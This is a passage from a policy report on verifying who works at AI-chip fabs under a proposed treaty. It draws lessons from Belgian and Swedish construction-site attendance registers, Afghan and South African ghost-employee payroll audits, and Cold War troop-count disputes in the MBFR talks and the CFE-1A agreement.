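In China's certificate campaign, officials knew who insured an engineer but had to infer where he worked. Belgium's register, Checkin@Work, also records the place of work. It covers work on buildings and other immovable property once the total cost of the site reaches €500,000, according to *Checkinatwork* on the official site Working in Belgium. It also covers meat processing.

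Every worker needs an entry for each working day before starting work. The entry links four things:

- the person's national number, or for someone insured abroad, the number of the notice filed before the posting;
- the company number of the firm that sent the person;
- the number of the site;
- the date.

The site number comes from the declaration of works, in which the main contractor tells the social-security office about the job and the firms involved. ALTIUS's *Posting Workers to Belgium* puts the penalty for not complying with that declaration at 5 percent of the works' value, which is €25,000 on a €500,000 job. The firm's staff are already in the social-security records, so inspectors can see from their desks who should be on site and who insures them. The European Labour Authority (2023) notes that this lets inspectors target their visits.

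However, the entries have been weak evidence that anyone came to the site. An employer can make them remotely and in advance, for several people and several days at once, so an entry may only show who was expected to come. The entries also don't record departures.

To close this gap, a Belgian law of 30 May 2026 requires building workers to register themselves on site, in real time, when they start and finish. Before the law passed, the payroll company Securex expected the change to apply from 2027 (*Towards mandatory check-in and check-out in construction from 2027*). Contract cleaners have had to do this since September 2024, and they also record their breaks, according to Working in Belgium's *Check In and Out at Work*. The cleaning rules list cleanrooms among the places covered.

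Belgium's workplace-safety council, the Hoge Raad voor Preventie en Bescherming op het werk, unanimously supported the change in *Advies nr. 281* (2026). But it warned that foreign workers could not yet use the mobile app and would have trouble registering at a site without a fixed device. A fab with foreign service engineers should install fixed readers for the same reason.

### Covering a fab's contractors

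A large building site, like a fab, may have people from dozens of firms working on it. In Sweden the developer provides the equipment for the register, and each building firm records the people working for it, including those it hires from an agency. The 2026 bill would make the firm name the agency too, or more exactly, whoever pays the person's social contributions and withholds the tax. The government rejected making agencies keep their own registers, because an agency with no presence on site could hardly know whether its entries were correct.

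A fab agreement could combine the two countries' rules. The company running the fab would be responsible for recording everyone on site each day, and each entry would name the firm that insures the person. Inspectors could then look up an agency operator in the agency's insurance records, and an ASML service engineer in ASML's, instead of flagging both as listed but unpaid. This would prevent many false alarms at a fab with many agency staff.

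The same entries can expose an undeclared contractor. Belgium's information security committee (Informatieveiligheidscomité) says in *Beraadslaging nr. 14/031* (2014) that subcontractors sometimes fail, deliberately or not, to tell the client that they have brought in subcontractors of their own. Because each worker's entry carries an employer's number, the client can spot the extra firm and complete the declaration. At a fab, an unfamiliar company in the log would give inspectors a reason to ask for its contract.

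A fab register's exemptions would need more care. Sweden exempts people who only load or unload goods at a building site for a short time, and Belgium exempts smaller building jobs. A fab register should have no minimum contract value, because a €100,000 maintenance contract might bring in the engineers who know a machine best.

The Netherlands has no common register. Several identity systems have come into use on its building sites since a collective agreement in 2015, but the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment said that a legal duty to identify and register everyone would be undesirable and disproportionate. FNV, CNV and AFNL (2025), two unions and a contractors' federation, asked it to reconsider. They wrote that many agency workers on building sites are not registered anywhere, and that these workers do not complain because they fear losing their jobs or housing.

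### What a gate log proves

A gate log is only useful if inspectors can get it before anyone changes it. According to the Swedish bill, electronic ledgers usually take much longer to produce on a visit than paper ones. Sometimes only an owner or manager can open them. The bill would let inspectors have the data sent straight to their tablet or computer. Fab inspectors should ask for this transfer first, at the gate. Under draft rules from the Swedish Tax Agency, any correction or late entry would have to show who made it and when, though an operator who controls the software could fake those details too.

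Even an unaltered log contains gaps. If the example fab's crews work twelve-hour shifts, about 1,290 people come in on an ordinary weekday. If 1 percent of them leave without badging out because a colleague is holding the door open, the log will still list about 13 people as in the building after they have left. An entry with no exit is therefore usually a false alarm. If the log records only entries, an engineer can badge in at eight, leave ten minutes later and appear to have worked all day.

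It is harder to detect people who badge in for absent colleagues. If 40 people each carried a colleague's badge as well as their own, the log would show 40 pairs of badges passing the gate within seconds of each other every morning. People who share a car also arrive together, so inspectors could compare the gate log with records of cleanroom entries and machine logins. People who share a car usually go to different rooms and use different machines, while an absent colleague's badge would not appear in those records unless the person carrying it kept using it. A state that controls the server could write the gate entries itself, but it would have to forge the door and login records to match.

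Comparing a headcount with the log is a much better test than using either alone. A low headcount could be due to flu, but workers at home with flu do not badge in, so they would be missing from the log too. If the fab makes false entries for its 200 diverted workers, the log will show about 1,012 people inside while inspectors count about 911, a gap that illness cannot explain. With 40 diverted workers, the gap is about 20, which is too small to notice from a headcount alone but clear when compared with an otherwise accurate log.

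If the fab makes no false entries, the log and the count will agree, but the log will show that 200 people on full pay have not come through the gate for months. To evade both checks, the state would have to bring people back often enough to leave a plausible record of entries.

### Who watches the gate

Belgian employers do not control the attendance file. In the cleaning sector, an employer who wants to correct an entry has to ask the social-security office within 30 days and send supporting documents. A fab could likewise send each entry to the inspectorate as the worker makes it. The operator could still send false entries, but it would have to do so every day, without knowing when inspectors might come to count the staff.

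Inspectors at the gate can check the person as well as the badge. On a weekday morning about 1,012 people arrive at the example fab. If comparing each face with a photograph takes five seconds, one lane needs 84 minutes and four lanes need 21. This would be inconvenient but possible, and inspectors would not have to do it every day. They could turn up at a randomly chosen shift change, make their own list and compare it with the operator's log for the same half hour. But they would have to cover every entrance at once, or the operator could say that anyone missing from their list had used another door.

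### Privacy and biometric attendance

A fingerprint or face reader could automate much of this work, but European law makes it difficult for employers to use one. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts biometric data that identify a person in a special category, which employers may process only under narrow exceptions. Employees' consent is rarely valid, because few feel free to refuse. In 2020 the Dutch data-protection authority fined a company €725,000 for scanning employees' fingerprints to record attendance. In 2024 the British regulator, applying similar rules, ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 staff. Serco Leisure had not shown why cards or fobs would not be enough.

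Ordinary attendance data are much easier to justify. The Informatieveiligheidscomité accepted the Belgian registers because employers have a legal duty to keep them and because the data are mostly limited to who was there and when. It also restricted access, so that workers see only their own entries, contractors see those of their own subcontractors, and the client sees the whole site. A fab agreement could copy these restrictions and give inspectors code numbers instead of workers' names until they draw a sample. This would also reduce the risk to engineers if the log leaked.

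For biometrics, a fab in Ireland or Germany would probably need a specific law. The fab could store each fingerprint template on the worker's card instead of in a central database. A government would also have a better argument for biometrics than Serco's, because a card alone is not enough when the company being inspected issues it.

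## Ghost employees on state payrolls: Afghanistan and South Africa

The Afghan army and police had fingerprints, iris scans and face scans of most of their members, which few European employers could lawfully collect to record attendance. Officials still drew pay for soldiers and police who did not exist. The United States funded the army's wages, so auditors from the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), a watchdog that reported to Congress, spent years comparing the army's staff lists with pay records and, less often, with the soldiers on a base. South Africa is now looking for ghost employees in peacetime, on a government payroll it funds itself.

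### From roll call to bank account

SIGAR's *Afghan National Army* (2015) describes how the army used daily attendance records to calculate salaries. Each unit commander reported who was present, in theory from soldiers' signatures on arrival and departure. Battalion staff entered each person's monthly attendance in a spreadsheet and hand-delivered or emailed it to corps headquarters. Officials there calculated the pay by hand, deducted absences and sent a payment request to the finance ministry's provincial staff. The ministry sent the money to one of four banks, which paid it into soldiers' accounts.

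The army's strength figures came from the same attendance reports. Corps headquarters sent totals to the defence ministry, which passed them to the Combined Security Transition Command–Afghanistan ("the command"), the US-led headquarters that funded the army. The United States used the figures to check requests for salary money. A commander who added 20 names had a bigger unit on paper and 20 more salaries to collect. The spreadsheet, the payroll and the national total would all match his report, because staff had used it to produce all three.

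Auditors found no sign that anyone senior to the unit commander supervised the roll call, and the command said it had too few people to attend. Units in Balkh and Kabul showed the auditors signed rosters. The roster in Herat had only tick marks, apparently all made by one person. The command pointed out that soldiers who cannot write may need ticks. That is a fair explanation, but a person filling in the ticks for everyone could mark absent soldiers as present.

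In early 2015, the command estimated that about 5 percent of soldiers got their wages in cash from a "trusted agent" who collected the money for them, so there was not even a bank transfer to a named account.

Some false entries had a motive other than theft. American defence officials said in 2008 that dead soldiers might stay on the payroll so that their families would have some income, because there was no official death benefit. An auditor would find it hard to tell such an entry from a commander's fraud.

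### Three surprise line-ups

The auditors also visited three units without saying in advance that they would check anyone. They had people line up and recorded their names, ranks and identity numbers. They checked 134 people against the army's personnel database and could match only 103, or 77 percent. The other 31 were not ghosts, because the auditors had seen them in person.

At the Herat unit, 39 people were present and the commander reported 17 absent. Officials said that five of the 17 were on duty elsewhere, four were on leave, three were in training and five were at the bank collecting their pay. These explanations are plausible, but they don't prove that the 17 soldiers exist, because a commander could give the same explanations for invented soldiers.

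The Kabul visit is the most useful one for fab inspectors. The auditors asked to see an air force maintenance section with 90 people assigned to it, and officials assembled 87. A headcount alone would have nearly matched the assigned number, but the auditors checked names and found that only 60 of the 87 belonged to the section. Another 16 came from three other sections, and the auditors could not place the remaining 11. The officials may have called in everyone nearby, and SIGAR did not accuse them of deliberately inflating the count.

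Three units, chosen partly by where it was safe to travel, are weak evidence about an army that reported 169,203 people. The Afghan defence ministry was responsible for fuller counts, but the command could produce only one report of such a count for 2013 and 2014. That count covered 268 air force personnel in Nangarhar province, of whom 43 were absent.

Without proper counts, estimates of the number of ghosts varied enormously. SIGAR (2016) quoted the police chief of Helmand province as saying that 40 to 50 percent of the roughly 26,000 soldiers and police assigned there (10,400 to 13,000 people) did not physically exist when he asked for help during operations. The province's governor said officials had found and removed at least 400 ghosts. The police chief was probably counting everyone who failed to turn up, and the governor only the names that officials had managed to disprove.

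### Linking a post, a person and a salary

In 2016 the US Department of Defense hired a technology firm, Netlinks, to build the Afghan Personnel and Pay System. SIGAR's *DOD'S Salary Payments to the Afghan Ministry of Defense* (2022) sets out the design, which required three things before anyone got paid:

- an approved post, from the ministry's official list of units and positions;
- a real person, whose identity card clerks had checked against a separate biometric database;
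- a salary, which the system would calculate from recorded attendance and send to the government's accounts.

This was a good design against invented soldiers. A commander could not get more salaries than he had approved posts, and he needed a living person to scan for each one. If the databases were linked, one man could not fill two posts, because his fingerprints would appear twice. But local staff still entered attendance, so a commander could mark an absent soldier as present.

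The United States also made its funding conditional on the rule. Under its funding terms for 2016, it would not pay anyone without an identity number linked to a complete biometric record.

### Why the missing names were not all ghosts

Until 2019 the command published the strength figures that Afghan units reported. It then began to count only people with a biometric enrolment and a sufficiently complete record in the new system, and the force shrank on paper:

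| Date of new count | People with valid records | Afghan-reported strength a year earlier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2019 | 272,465 | 314,242 | 41,777 |
| 28 July 2019 | 253,850 | 312,328 | 58,478 |

According to SIGAR's *Report to the United States Congress* (2019), the command would not read the last column as a count of ghosts because "it is not known why the Afghan reported numbers are higher."

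Unfinished data entry could explain much of the first gap. At the end of February 2019, only 91 percent of the soldiers and 69 percent of the police whom the Afghans reported had a post and a complete enough record in the system. Those percentages imply that about 53,000 of the people in the last Afghan figures did not. By late May the new count was about 34,000 below those figures, so the shortfall had shrunk by some 19,000 in three months. Clerks had presumably been completing records, and the command had also cut the number of required entries from 20 to seven or eight. Many people who looked like ghosts in February were probably real but had incomplete records. Others may have had no record because they did not exist, and the totals cannot separate the two groups.

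Much of the further fall by July had a different cause. SIGAR (2019) explains that officials at a defence ministry conference to clean up its records removed about 25,000 people from their posts because they had died, deserted or otherwise left. These had been real soldiers rather than invented names, though anyone who went on collecting their pay was stealing it. The new count also left out people who had enrolled but did not yet have an approved post.

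The Department of Defense had expected the true strength to lie between the Afghan figures and the new ones. Teams visiting police units found 771 officers who were not in the system, which supports that expectation.

Some of the missing names were certainly ghosts. SIGAR's investigators found that officials in both security ministries and at provincial police headquarters had created payroll records for people who did not exist. Elsewhere, police officers' pay continued after they had resigned or died, and the conspirators moved it to other accounts and shared it. The investigators did not give a national total for either fraud.

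### What a fingerprint proves

The Afghan defence ministry denied that the 2019 figures were evidence of ghost soldiers and pointed out that the biometric system had recognised its soldiers, according to TOLOnews' *Reports On 'Ghost Soldiers' In Afghan Army Discussed*. A ministry spokesman, Rohullah Ahmadzai, told TOLOnews that 100 percent of army personnel were physically present on duty. That figure is hard to believe, because some soldiers in any army are always on leave or in hospital.

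Later that year, the command's own teams took lists of names from the pay system to units in three army corps and looked for the people. The share who were not there ranged from 10 percent to 60 percent. The command stressed that an absent soldier might be on a mission, on leave, wounded or recently transferred, as well as dead or a deserter. Even so, a range that wide shows that the pay records were not a reliable record of who was at work.

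Biometric enrolment proves that a living person with certain fingerprints was at a scanner on a certain day. Afghan soldiers had to renew their identity cards in person every three years, so a soldier who deserted the week after enrolling could keep a valid card for almost three years, and he would stay on the payroll until somebody removed him. To prove attendance, the army would have had to scan soldiers at every shift, much as Belgian builders must now register on site each day.

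Enrolment at a declared fab would help expose stand-ins but not diverted workers, who could come in on enrolment day, give their scans and return to the hidden fab that evening.

The Afghan field checks soon became rare. The command considered them dangerous and said it would look for other ways to test the records. Then the pandemic restricted physical counts, and officials later blamed the restrictions for errors in the data.

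### Paying outside the system

The command declared the pay system fully operational for the army in October 2019. In its July 2022 audit, SIGAR concluded that the Department of Defense had not used the system as intended and had made at least $232 million in questionable salary payments. The command had calculated $191.9 million of this outside the system, and had paid the other $40.1 million in excess of what the system's payroll reports supported.

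For example, in November 2019 the command authorised $87.8 million for two months' wages, which it calculated by multiplying an average payment of $487.79 by an estimated 180,000 people. A payment calculated this way covers ghosts as well as soldiers, because it does not depend on any individual's record.

The whole design depended on a link to the biometric database, but that link did not exist. Clerks typed biometric reference numbers into the pay system by hand. The command did not sign an agreement to connect the two databases until February 2021, and the work was unfinished when the Afghan government collapsed that August.

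The auditors made the comparison themselves, using a week of data from February 2021. Out of about 175,000 pay records, they found 7,714 biometric reference numbers that were missing from the biometric database. The United States had paid at least $11.3 million to the people listed under those numbers. That rate, about 4 percent, is close to the rate of clerical error in the American social security file, so typing mistakes might explain many of the missing numbers. More than 1,000 records had an invalid national identity number, such as a single X or a row of zeros, and one record gave 2050 as the year a soldier joined the army.

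Fraud was also possible after the system had produced a correct list. American officials said that the Afghan finance ministry could change the payment data before it reached the banks, and that nobody would notice as long as the total stayed the same. A fab could swap 40 names on a payroll of 2,000 without changing the total, so inspectors need the individual entries.

Real soldiers also lost money. Between January and September 2020, people registered in the system earned about $354 million, but almost $55 million of that never appeared in the banks' records of payments. Unpaid soldiers have a reason to complain, and their complaints would have helped an auditor, but a diverted engineer who still receives a full salary has no such reason.

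The Department of Defense disputed parts of the audit. It said that it had used the system as intended and that SIGAR had probably overestimated how inaccurate the pay calculations were. For example, the auditors had found payments to units that were not on the approved list, but a former manager of the system thought this was likely due to frequent changes to the list. That explanation is believable for some of the units. Officials also said that a biometric recheck had removed more than 20,000 people from the system, but they gave the auditors no documents to show it. They said the data had been destroyed during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, so the dispute would now be very hard to settle.

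The $232 million in payments is questionable because nobody could trace it to a verified person or an authorised expense, but much of it may have reached soldiers who were doing their jobs.

### South Africa's 4,323 flags

In its 2025 budget, South Africa's National Treasury announced a search for ghost workers, together with the department that runs the public service. The search covers all national and provincial departments. *Probe flags over 4K 'ghosts' drawing state salaries* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that the auditors are looking for invented, dead or unverified people who draw a state salary, and for irregular payments. To find the dead, they presumably have to compare the payroll with the population register.

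The Treasury reported 4,323 high-risk cases in its budget statement of 21 October 2026. The Rio Times' *South Africa Audits 4,323 Ghost Worker Cases* (2026) reports that officials flagged these records in February and were still checking them in person eight months later. A flag is not proof of fraud, and the number of ghost employees could be 400 or 4,000. The Afghan case is a good reason not to estimate that number before the physical checks produce a result.

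South Africa's Treasury also instructed people on the government payroll to confirm their identity and job details on a website, using a unique QR code on their payslips. They had two months from 15 June 2026 to do so, according to SAnews' *KZN backs National Treasury drive to eliminate ghost employees* (2026). This shortens the list of people to investigate with little effort, because most honest employees will respond and officials can concentrate on those who don't. But whoever collects a ghost's salary may well receive the ghost's payslip too, so much depends on what other proof of identity the website requires. A real employee can also fill in a web form from anywhere, so every worker diverted from a fab to a hidden site could do it from there.

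In-person checks take longer, but they also protect real employees whose records contain errors. The chair of the South African parliament's public service committee welcomed the Treasury's effort to eliminate ghost workers but warned against losing critical skills and institutional knowledge (Parliament of South Africa, *Public Service Committee Chair Welcomes Treasury Efforts to Eliminate Ghost Workers*).

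### Who gains from a longer list

In both countries the party paying the wages wants a true list, but some of the people who supply or handle the names can profit from a false one. In Afghanistan, the pay system was never linked to the government's accounts. American officials said Afghan officials had delayed the link because it would have removed "the most productive corruption stream within the pay process."

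The Americans wanted accurate payrolls but did not always insist on them. In September 2019 their command paid $32.4 million in back wages for people who were not registered in the pay system, although it could not establish which claims were valid. Defence officials later suggested that it may have done so to keep up morale or avoid bad press. Strict enforcement would have stopped the pay of real soldiers with bad paperwork during a war.

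In Afghanistan, at least, the soldier, the commander and the foreign paymaster had conflicting interests. Fab inspectors could not count on such conflicts if the state itself was cheating, and they would have no wages to withhold.

Inspectors would formally have a stronger penalty, since under the 2025 draft treaty a fab that they cannot monitor has to stop making AI chips. But that penalty would be very hard to use over 40 unexplained absences at a plant worth tens of billions of dollars, and the pressure to accept another excuse would be enormous. States would do better to agree how many unexplained names trigger a second visit, and how many count as a failure to declare, before anyone knows whose fab will be the first to reach either number.

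## Counting soldiers under European arms control, 1973 to 1992

In October 1973 NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance of Eastern Europe, began talks in Vienna on reducing their armies in Central Europe. The talks, known as Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR), ended in February 1989 without a treaty. For much of that time the two sides argued about how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact had. In 1992 European and North American states agreed to limit their military personnel, but they gave inspectors very little power to check the numbers.

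In both cases governments declared their own personnel to a rival, as a state would when it declared a chip factory's staff. Unlike the United States, which later paid the Afghan army, NATO did not pay the Polish or Soviet army, so it could not ask to see their payrolls.

### A gap of more than 150,000 soldiers

The talks covered troops in West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg on one side, and East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia on the other. NATO wanted each alliance to come down to about 700,000 ground troops in this area, so the starting number determined how many people each would have to send home. Brady (1981), in *Negotiating European Security*, gives the competing figures for the Warsaw Pact:

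| Source of the figure | Warsaw Pact ground troops | Cut needed to reach 700,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Western estimate, November 1973 | 925,000 | 225,000 |
| Eastern declaration for January 1976 | 805,000 | 105,000 |
| Revised Western estimate for January 1976 | more than 960,000 | more than 260,000 |

The East denied having more troops than NATO and at first proposed that both sides cut by about 17 percent. In June 1978 it accepted the 700,000 ceiling, but only if the West accepted Eastern data. Earlier that year both sides had broken their figures down further, and the gap was widest for Soviet and Polish troops. They exchanged new figures in June 1980, and the gap was still about 150,000.

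The East stood to gain by leaving soldiers off its list, because it would not have to withdraw them, and NATO thought the Eastern figures did omit some. Those soldiers were like a fab's unlisted workers. A state that has diverted engineers from a declared fab gains instead by keeping them on the list, and nobody in Vienna had to look for soldiers who were listed but absent from their barracks.

### How each side got its number

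Western analysts estimated the Warsaw Pact's troop numbers without counting soldiers. They worked out which units the Pact had and assumed a standard number of people for each type. NATO working figures from August 1973 came from tables of unit strength that the allies had agreed among themselves.

A secret Polish staff report, which the CIA (1980) obtained and translated, shows how misleading a standard staffing table could be. One type of Soviet anti-aircraft missile battalion had 109 people in peacetime, while the Polish version had 177. An analyst who applied the Soviet figure to ten Polish battalions would have missed 680 people. At one kind of radar station, Soviet crews had eight to ten people, while Polish crews had 15.

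The date of a count could also affect the result. The Soviet army often kept trained specialists on for two or three months while they handed their equipment over to new conscripts, so in November a unit might have two people for one post. In the Polish army, about a third of sergeants and junior specialists were away at training schools at any time, although they held posts in their units.

Western estimates were weakest for supply and other support troops. *MBFR Options* (Hill 1983), a paper for the White House, reports that American intelligence had no direct way to count Warsaw Pact personnel and had low confidence in its figures for non-combat units. Those units made up about a quarter of the Pact's ground forces, or about 240,000 of the estimated 960,000 troops. Overestimating support troops could explain the whole gap only if most of those 240,000 did not exist, which seems unlikely,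 but it could explain part of the gap.

The Western allies also disagreed among themselves, and the number that NATO defended in Vienna was partly the outcome of a committee vote. An undated instruction in CIA files told American delegates to a NATO data conference to record a formal reservation and offer figures they thought were better if the others voted for Warsaw Pact totals materially higher than those agreed in June.

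The East had its own personnel records, but it gave the West only totals and did not show how it had compiled them. Brady thinks the two sides may have been counting different people. The West counted everyone in army uniform as ground troops, whereas the East counted those doing work that ground troops normally do. The West would count a uniformed conscript who spent two years building roads, for example, but the East could leave him out and still claim that its figure was correct.

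The West asked for figures for each division and a longer discussion of the counting rules. The East replied that this was a way of extracting information about how its forces were organised, and that the West could not promise the extra detail would settle the matter. The East was right that the West could not promise this, but nobody can find out where two totals diverge without breaking them down.

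Two governments could likewise count the same fab's staff honestly and differ by several hundred people if one included contractors and the other did not.

### A category to fit a number

The Polish report also shows how the East prepared its 1980 figures. In late March of that year, three months before the new data exchange, a Polish delegation visited the Soviet General Staff in Moscow. The Soviets presented draft figures for both countries' forces. They suggested that Poland declare a new category of troops it had so far kept out of the talks, and said a total of 13,000 people in that category would be desirable. They gave the staff and students of Poland's aviation schools as an example.

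Marshal Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, was worried about how this would look while the Soviet Union was publicizing its withdrawal of 20,000 troops from East Germany. The Soviets insisted that the new category must not imply that Poland was disclosing soldiers it had concealed. The surviving scan of the draft figures is hard to read, but the totals add up if Poland's declared ground force rises from 148,600 to 161,600 and the Soviet force falls from 426,300 to 404,800.

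The Soviets named a number first and then looked for people to fill it, which looks bad. Perhaps the aviation schools had about 13,000 people and the Soviets already knew that. Either way, the Polish declaration was not independent of the Soviet one, because the same general staff had drafted both. The delegations left the idea for further study. The 13,000 people would have closed less than a tenth of the gap.

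### What is now known about the true figures

The documents that have become available since the Cold War contain more about the Warsaw Pact's tactics than about how many soldiers it actually had. Bluth, a scholar of international relations who used East German military files, writes that the East wanted to preserve its advantages while restricting the West German army. That would be a motive for declaring too few soldiers, but it does not show how many the East left out.

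In July 1988, the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, told a meeting of Warsaw Pact defence ministers that any figures they published had to be accurate, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting*. He said that the other side already knew the Pact's strength to within about 10,000 men. Western intelligence would notice if the published figure was too low, and inspectors would find out on the spot if it was too high.

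Yazov credited Western intelligence with more ability than it claimed. Hill had warned in a paper five years earlier that the United States might fail to notice promptly if the East exceeded a limit by several tens of thousands of people. Yazov was also trying to persuade reluctant allies to publish, and in the same speech he said that NATO and the Pact had roughly equal numbers of personnel. His remark is good evidence that by 1988 the Soviet leadership no longer expected a false figure to go undetected, but weaker evidence that the Western estimate had been right in 1976.

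The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* reported that the Warsaw Pact published detailed figures for the first time in January 1989 and claimed "rough parity" with NATO. The newspaper's *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data* reported that NATO's supreme commander, General John Galvin, found some of the numbers confusing and said he definitely did not agree about parity. The Western estimate was probably closer to the truth than the Eastern declaration, because in 1980 the East was looking for excluded troops to add to its count. It is still unclear how much of the gap came from concealment and how much from different counting rules.

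### Agree on the number first, or inspect first?

In December 1979 the West proposed verifying a first round of cuts through inspections, regular exchanges of detailed data, and advance notice of troop movements into the area. Troops would have to enter and leave through declared points with permanent observers. The East had long maintained that satellites were enough and that anything more was an excuse for spying. It softened its position in 1980, and in June 1983 it proposed a treaty with some on-site inspection and observers at permanent crossing points. Nearly all of these measures would start only after the reductions were complete.

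Until then the United States had refused to sign anything before both sides agreed on the number of Eastern troops. Hill's paper, written that August, set out three choices for the Reagan administration. It could keep insisting on an agreed number before signing. It could sign a treaty first and use inspections to settle the number before anyone withdrew. Or it could let 13,000 American and 30,000 Soviet troops leave first and settle the number afterwards.

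The first choice protected a coherent position but would probably prolong a ten-year-old deadlock. The second would force the Soviets to argue against inspection, when they preferred to accuse the West of inflating its estimates. Inspectors would visit a random sample of Eastern units, which might push the East to withdraw undeclared troops quietly before the visits began. But the East would see the inspections as a very intrusive way for the West to prove its own data.

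West Germany and Britain favoured versions of the third choice, partly because voters would see some progress. Its drawback was that the number might never be settled, and the United States would then have brought home 13,000 troops that, for political reasons, it could not send back.

According to an annex to the paper, all the measures would have limited value. The data exchange was the most promising, because a detailed Eastern statement would give analysts something specific to test. Inspections could show how units were organised, especially the poorly understood support units, but they would not yield a direct count of Eastern personnel, because neither side was likely to grant the other the necessary access. Even with every measure in place, the West would have found it extremely hard to detect extra Soviet troops spread thinly among existing units.

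Inspectors at a fab have less reason to settle the starting number in advance, since they can count the people in one building on the first day. But the warning about the third choice still applies. A government that closes its own fabs in return for a rival's staff declaration may not be able to reassemble its workforce if the declaration turns out to be false.

### The 1992 limits on personnel

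The end of the Cold War made a different approach possible. In 1990 the states of both alliances signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty), which limited tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. They added an agreement on personnel, CFE-1A, at Helsinki in July 1992. It was politically but not legally binding, according to the OSCE's *Concluding Act of the Negotiation on Personnel Strength of Conventional Armed Forces*, and its limits applied from November 1995.

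CFE-1A avoided the dispute over starting numbers by letting each state set its own troop ceiling. Russia's was 1,450,000 in the territory the treaty covered, Germany's 345,000, Luxembourg's 900 and Iceland's zero. A state could raise its ceiling with 42 days' notice unless another state objected. The East had pressed for national ceilings throughout the 1970s, but the West had resisted them because it wanted to be able to replace one ally's troops with another's.

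The *Concluding Act of the Negotiation on Personnel Strength of Conventional Armed Forces* (full text from the Federation of American Scientists) required each state to report every December how many people served in its forces. States had to break the figures down to brigades and regiments for the army and to wings for the air force, and give the coordinates of each unit's base. Separate clauses cover headquarters, air defence, rear services and reservists called up for more than 90 days.

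The rules on whom to count were much better than anything in the MBFR talks. Internal security troops did not count towards the ceiling, but states still had to report their numbers by region, so a dispute over whether some troops belonged under the limit would at least start from a known number. If a state moved a unit to an organisation outside the limit, the unit's personnel still counted towards the ceiling for at least a year, after which the state had to justify leaving them out. A fab agreement could copy both rules by requiring a state to report the contractors it leaves off the staff declaration, and to keep engineers on the declaration for a year after transferring them to a contractor.

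States reported each unit's authorised peacetime strength, meaning the number of people it was supposed to have, on the understanding that this would "approximate" the number actually serving. They sent the report on 15 December with figures valid for 1 January, which was possible because authorised strength, unlike a headcount, can be known in advance.

Counting authorised posts was a sensible shortcut for enforcing a ceiling on troops. An army short of recruits would report more soldiers than it had, which did no harm to anyone worried about large armies. The same method would fail badly at a fab. If the example fab declared 2,000 authorised posts, its declaration would be accurate even if 200 of the engineers were working 500 kilometres away.

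Each state was responsible for its own data, and receiving another state's report did not imply "validation or acceptance" of it. The exchange could therefore go ahead every year without the argument that had blocked the MBFR talks. Inspectors at a fab should insist on the same wording, so that a state cannot later claim that they approved its staff list by receiving it.

### What inspectors could ask

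CFE-1A borrowed its inspections from the CFE Treaty, which allowed visits to declared military sites and challenge inspections elsewhere. During these visits inspectors had the following rights concerning personnel:

- At a declared site, the opening briefing had to include the number of people serving in each reported unit based there. If it differed from the latest annual report, the hosts had to explain why.
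- The same briefing had to cover other brigades, regiments and independent battalions at the site, within the main categories of ground, air and centrally controlled forces.
- In a challenge inspection, the hosts had to give the number and explain any difference only if inspectors asked, and only for reported units whose facilities they were inspecting.
- Inspectors could ask whether a particular building was a barracks or a dining hall, and could enter the facilities that the treaty opened to inspection.
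- They had to record the numbers they were given and could add written comments about them.

The agreement gave inspectors no right to line soldiers up and count them, see a roll call or pay records, or ask for anyone by name. The briefing officer had to explain any difference between his figure and the annual report's, for example if he said a regiment had 1,450 people and the report said 1,500. If the figures matched, he didn't have to explain even a half-empty dining hall, though the inspectors could note it and their government could raise the matter in the treaty's standing committee.

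A fab inspector with only the CFE-1A rights could compare what a manager said on Tuesday with what the state had written in December.

### How the limits worked in practice

Wallner (1997), in *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements*, found that states carried out CFE-1A largely without difficulty. By 1996 they had cut their forces by well over a million people in total. Wallner attributed the cuts more to tight budgets than to the agreement, because states had chosen their own ceilings and many could no longer afford to reach them.

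Azerbaijan was the only state known to have exceeded its ceiling, and the violation came to light because Azerbaijan itself reported it in November 1995. Its next report, in January 1996, put it back under the limit. A state that reported a falsely low number might never have been detected, so the near-perfect compliance record is hard to interpret.

The agreement was also set to last only as long as the CFE Treaty. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in December 2007 and stopped accepting inspections under it. It formally withdrew in November 2023, and the NATO members that belonged to the treaty then suspended it. Inspectors who depend on a state's annual reports can no longer check that state once the reports stop, so they need to keep their own records of whom they have seen and where.

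### Why tanks were easier to verify than people

The CFE Treaty was far stricter about equipment. States had to remove surplus weapons by agreed procedures, and by November 1995 they had removed 47,424 of them, or 95 percent of what the treaty required. States also inspected one another 2,351 times over the same period, according to Wallner, and the inspections confirmed most of the reported information.

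States still argued about counts when they counted equipment. Russia left the weapons of its marines and coast guard out of its figures for the regions near its northern and southern borders, along with those of a paratroop regiment on peacekeeping duty. This greatly reduced its surplus there on paper. But the other states knew which vehicles were in dispute, whereas in the MBFR talks neither side could identify the 150,000 soldiers in dispute.

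Soldiers were harder to count than tanks. A tank is large, stays where its crew parks it and can be defined by its weight and gun, while soldiers go on leave, attend courses and can change status on paper. Satellites could help find tanks but could not tell a full barracks from one that was two thirds full. A fab's staff are hard to count for the same reasons, and its lithography machines, the closest equivalent to tanks, will always be easier to verify than the engineers who run them.

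Scale was a larger obstacle in Europe than it would be at a fab. Counting more than 960,000 people across three countries on the same day would have taken a very large number of inspectors, and the East could have moved people between bases during the count. The example fab has about 1,012 people inside on a weekday morning, and a small team could count them all that morning.

A fab's gates help even more, because everyone who works there has to come through one of them. The West wanted observers at entry and exit points in Central Europe, where they would have seen Soviet forces crossing in but not a Polish conscript joining a Polish regiment. A gate log that records each person's employer, as Belgium's site register does, would also avoid the dispute over uniforms and functions.

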